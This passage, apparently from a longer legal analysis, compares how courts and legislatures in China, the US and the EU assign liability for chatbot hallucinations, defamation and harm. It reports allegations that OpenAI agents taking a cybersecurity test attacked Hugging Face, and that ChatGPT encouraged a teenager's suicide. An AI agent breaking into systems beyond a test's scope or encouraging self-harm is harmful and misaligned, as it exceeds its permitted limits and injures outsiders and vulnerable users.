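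The Hangzhou Internet Court in China seems at first to take the opposite view, because it found a provider not liable for its chatbot's false answer. In June 2025, a user asked a chatbot app about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he challenged the answer, the chatbot promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"*.

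The user lost his case. *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, Cai's October 2026 analysis, sets out the court's three findings. The AI isn't a legal person, so its promise didn't bind the company. A chatbot is a service, so China's strict liability for defective products doesn't apply to it. The company wasn't at fault, because it had warned users about errors and taken steps to reduce them, while the user had shown no actual harm. Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, notes that neither side appealed and the judgment is final.

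The Canadian tribunal and the Hangzhou court both assumed that a chatbot can't be responsible for itself. The tribunal therefore treated the chatbot's words as the airline's, while the Hangzhou court concluded that nobody had made a promise, since AI "cannot make legally recognized expressions of intent" (City News Service's translation). This is close to what Löhr calls a speech act responsibility gap. The court accepted the gap for promises but held that the company still had a duty to take care.

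The two rulings differ more in their reasoning than in their results. Air Canada's chatbot described the airline's own fares, which the airline could easily have checked, and Moffatt spent money because of the answer. The Chinese chatbot described a university that its operator did not run, and its offer of 100,000 yuan was hard to take seriously. If a Chinese airline's chatbot misstated the airline's own refund policy and a passenger lost money, the airline might well be found at fault under the Hangzhou court's test.

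Chinese courts have been stricter about defamatory chatbot output. OECD's *Chinese Courts Rule Against AI Platforms for Defamation and Copyright Infringement* (2026) reports that a court ordered Baidu, a search company, to apologise after its AI generated a false claim that a lawyer had been sentenced to prison. MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) describes an appeal ruling, possibly in the same dispute, that held the provider liable but did not impose strict liability. Liang describes the Chinese approach as strict on illegal content and transparency but pragmatic about accuracy.

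### Physical and psychological harm

Lawsuits over deaths and injuries raise the question of whether a chatbot is a product. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company that lets users talk to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son took his own life in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the company was liable.

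In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide and discussed methods with him. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued, among other things, that he had misused the service in ways the company couldn't foresee. The foreseeability argument depends on how broadly the court defines the harm, because a product with millions of weekly users will have some who are suicidal.

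California's own lawsuit against OpenAI, which the Los Angeles Times reported on 16 November 2026, is about more than generated text. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that July was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The state still has to prove this. The case could set an important precedent because the agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and such tests involve trying to break into computers, but not those of another company.

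### What legislatures have changed

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law creates no new liability. Defendants may still argue that their system didn't cause the harm, that somebody else was partly at fault, or that nobody could have foreseen it.

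Companies often claim both that no one told an AI system to do what it did and that no one could have expected anything like it. Under AB 316, the first claim is no longer a defence in California, but the second still can be. OpenAI would presumably have to rely on the second in the Hugging Face case.

The European Union made a bigger change with its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024. It replaces rules from 1985 that left it unclear whether software counted as a product. The new rules explicitly cover software and AI systems, except free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. They apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A chatbot released earlier generally stays under the old rules, unless a later update changes it substantially.

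Under the directive, a victim must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product and how any ability to keep learning after release affects it. A model's developer can also be liable if another company builds the model into a product and the model is the defective part.

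Proving a defect in a neural network would be very hard for most people, so the directive gives them some help. A victim with a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. The court must also presume a defect, unless the company disproves it, if any of these conditions is met:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence as ordered.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent that kind of damage.
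- An obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use caused the damage.
- Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the victim shows that a defect is likely.

The last condition can also support a presumption that the defect caused the damage.

Companies keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under their control. This defence would fail for hallucination, which researchers have documented for years. It might have worked for a company whose fine-tuned model began producing malicious output in 2024, before anyone had published research on emergent misalignment. It would be much harder to use now, because the test is based on existing scientific knowledge, even if the company was unaware of it.

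But the directive lets individuals claim compensation only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data they don't use for work. It doesn't cover damage to reputation or purely financial losses, such as Moffatt's fare. It also excludes information as such from its definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, under the old rules, that printing a dangerous health tip didn't make a newspaper a defective product. Courts will have to decide whether the directive applies when a chatbot recommends a poisonous dose, since the answer is information but the software that produced it is a product.

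Since the Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive, people claiming for other kinds of loss have had to rely on national law, as the Munich publisher did.

### One false answer under different rules

Suppose a head teacher asks a chatbot about Lena Brandt, a music teacher who has applied for a job. It answers that she has a conviction for stealing from pupils. This is false, but the head teacher believes it and hires someone else. A line under the chat window warns that answers may contain mistakes. Brandt's prospects depend on where she sues, and often on whether she had already complained to the developer about the same falsehood. These are the likely outcomes, assuming that other courts follow the rulings above:

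| Rules | If she had never complained | If the developer had ignored her complaint |
|---|---|---|
| US, as a private person | Must prove the developer was careless | The same, with much better evidence |
| US, as a public figure | Very likely loses | Could win if the people responsible knew |
| Germany | May get an order to stop; compensation requires fault | Likely gets the order, and has a stronger claim for compensation |
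| China | Depends on the developer's warnings and safeguards | Good chance of an apology or compensation |
| New EU product rules | Nothing for her reputation or the lost job | The same |

The warning would help the developer less than OpenAI's warning helped it against Walters, because this reader believed the answer and Brandt lost a job. In Germany, the warning might not help at all if the court followed the Munich ruling, though a judge could treat an answer with a warning beside it differently from an overview without one. In China, the warning would be part of the evidence that the developer had taken care.

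If the stress made Brandt ill, a doctor's diagnosis could bring her within the EU's product liability rules. She would then have to persuade the court that the software was defective and not merely a carrier of false information. The Air Canada decision wouldn't help her in any jurisdiction, because it protects customers who rely on a company's statements, and here it was the head teacher who relied on the statement.

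If the answer had instead appeared in recruitment software that another company built on the developer's model, the Hamm ruling suggests that a German court wouldn't let that company blame the chatbot or its training data. The head teacher could be liable too if he had then posted the accusation online. MLex's *Beijing court rejects AI defense in defamation case* reports a ruling that people who publish AI-generated text remain responsible for verifying it.

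Before any of this, Brandt has to find out about the answer and prove that someone received it. The Munich publisher needed the copies it had saved of the overviews because Google refused to accept that they had ever appeared. Most employers don't save what a chatbot told them about a rejected applicant. If Brandt typed the same question a week later, she might get a different answer that wouldn't help her in court.
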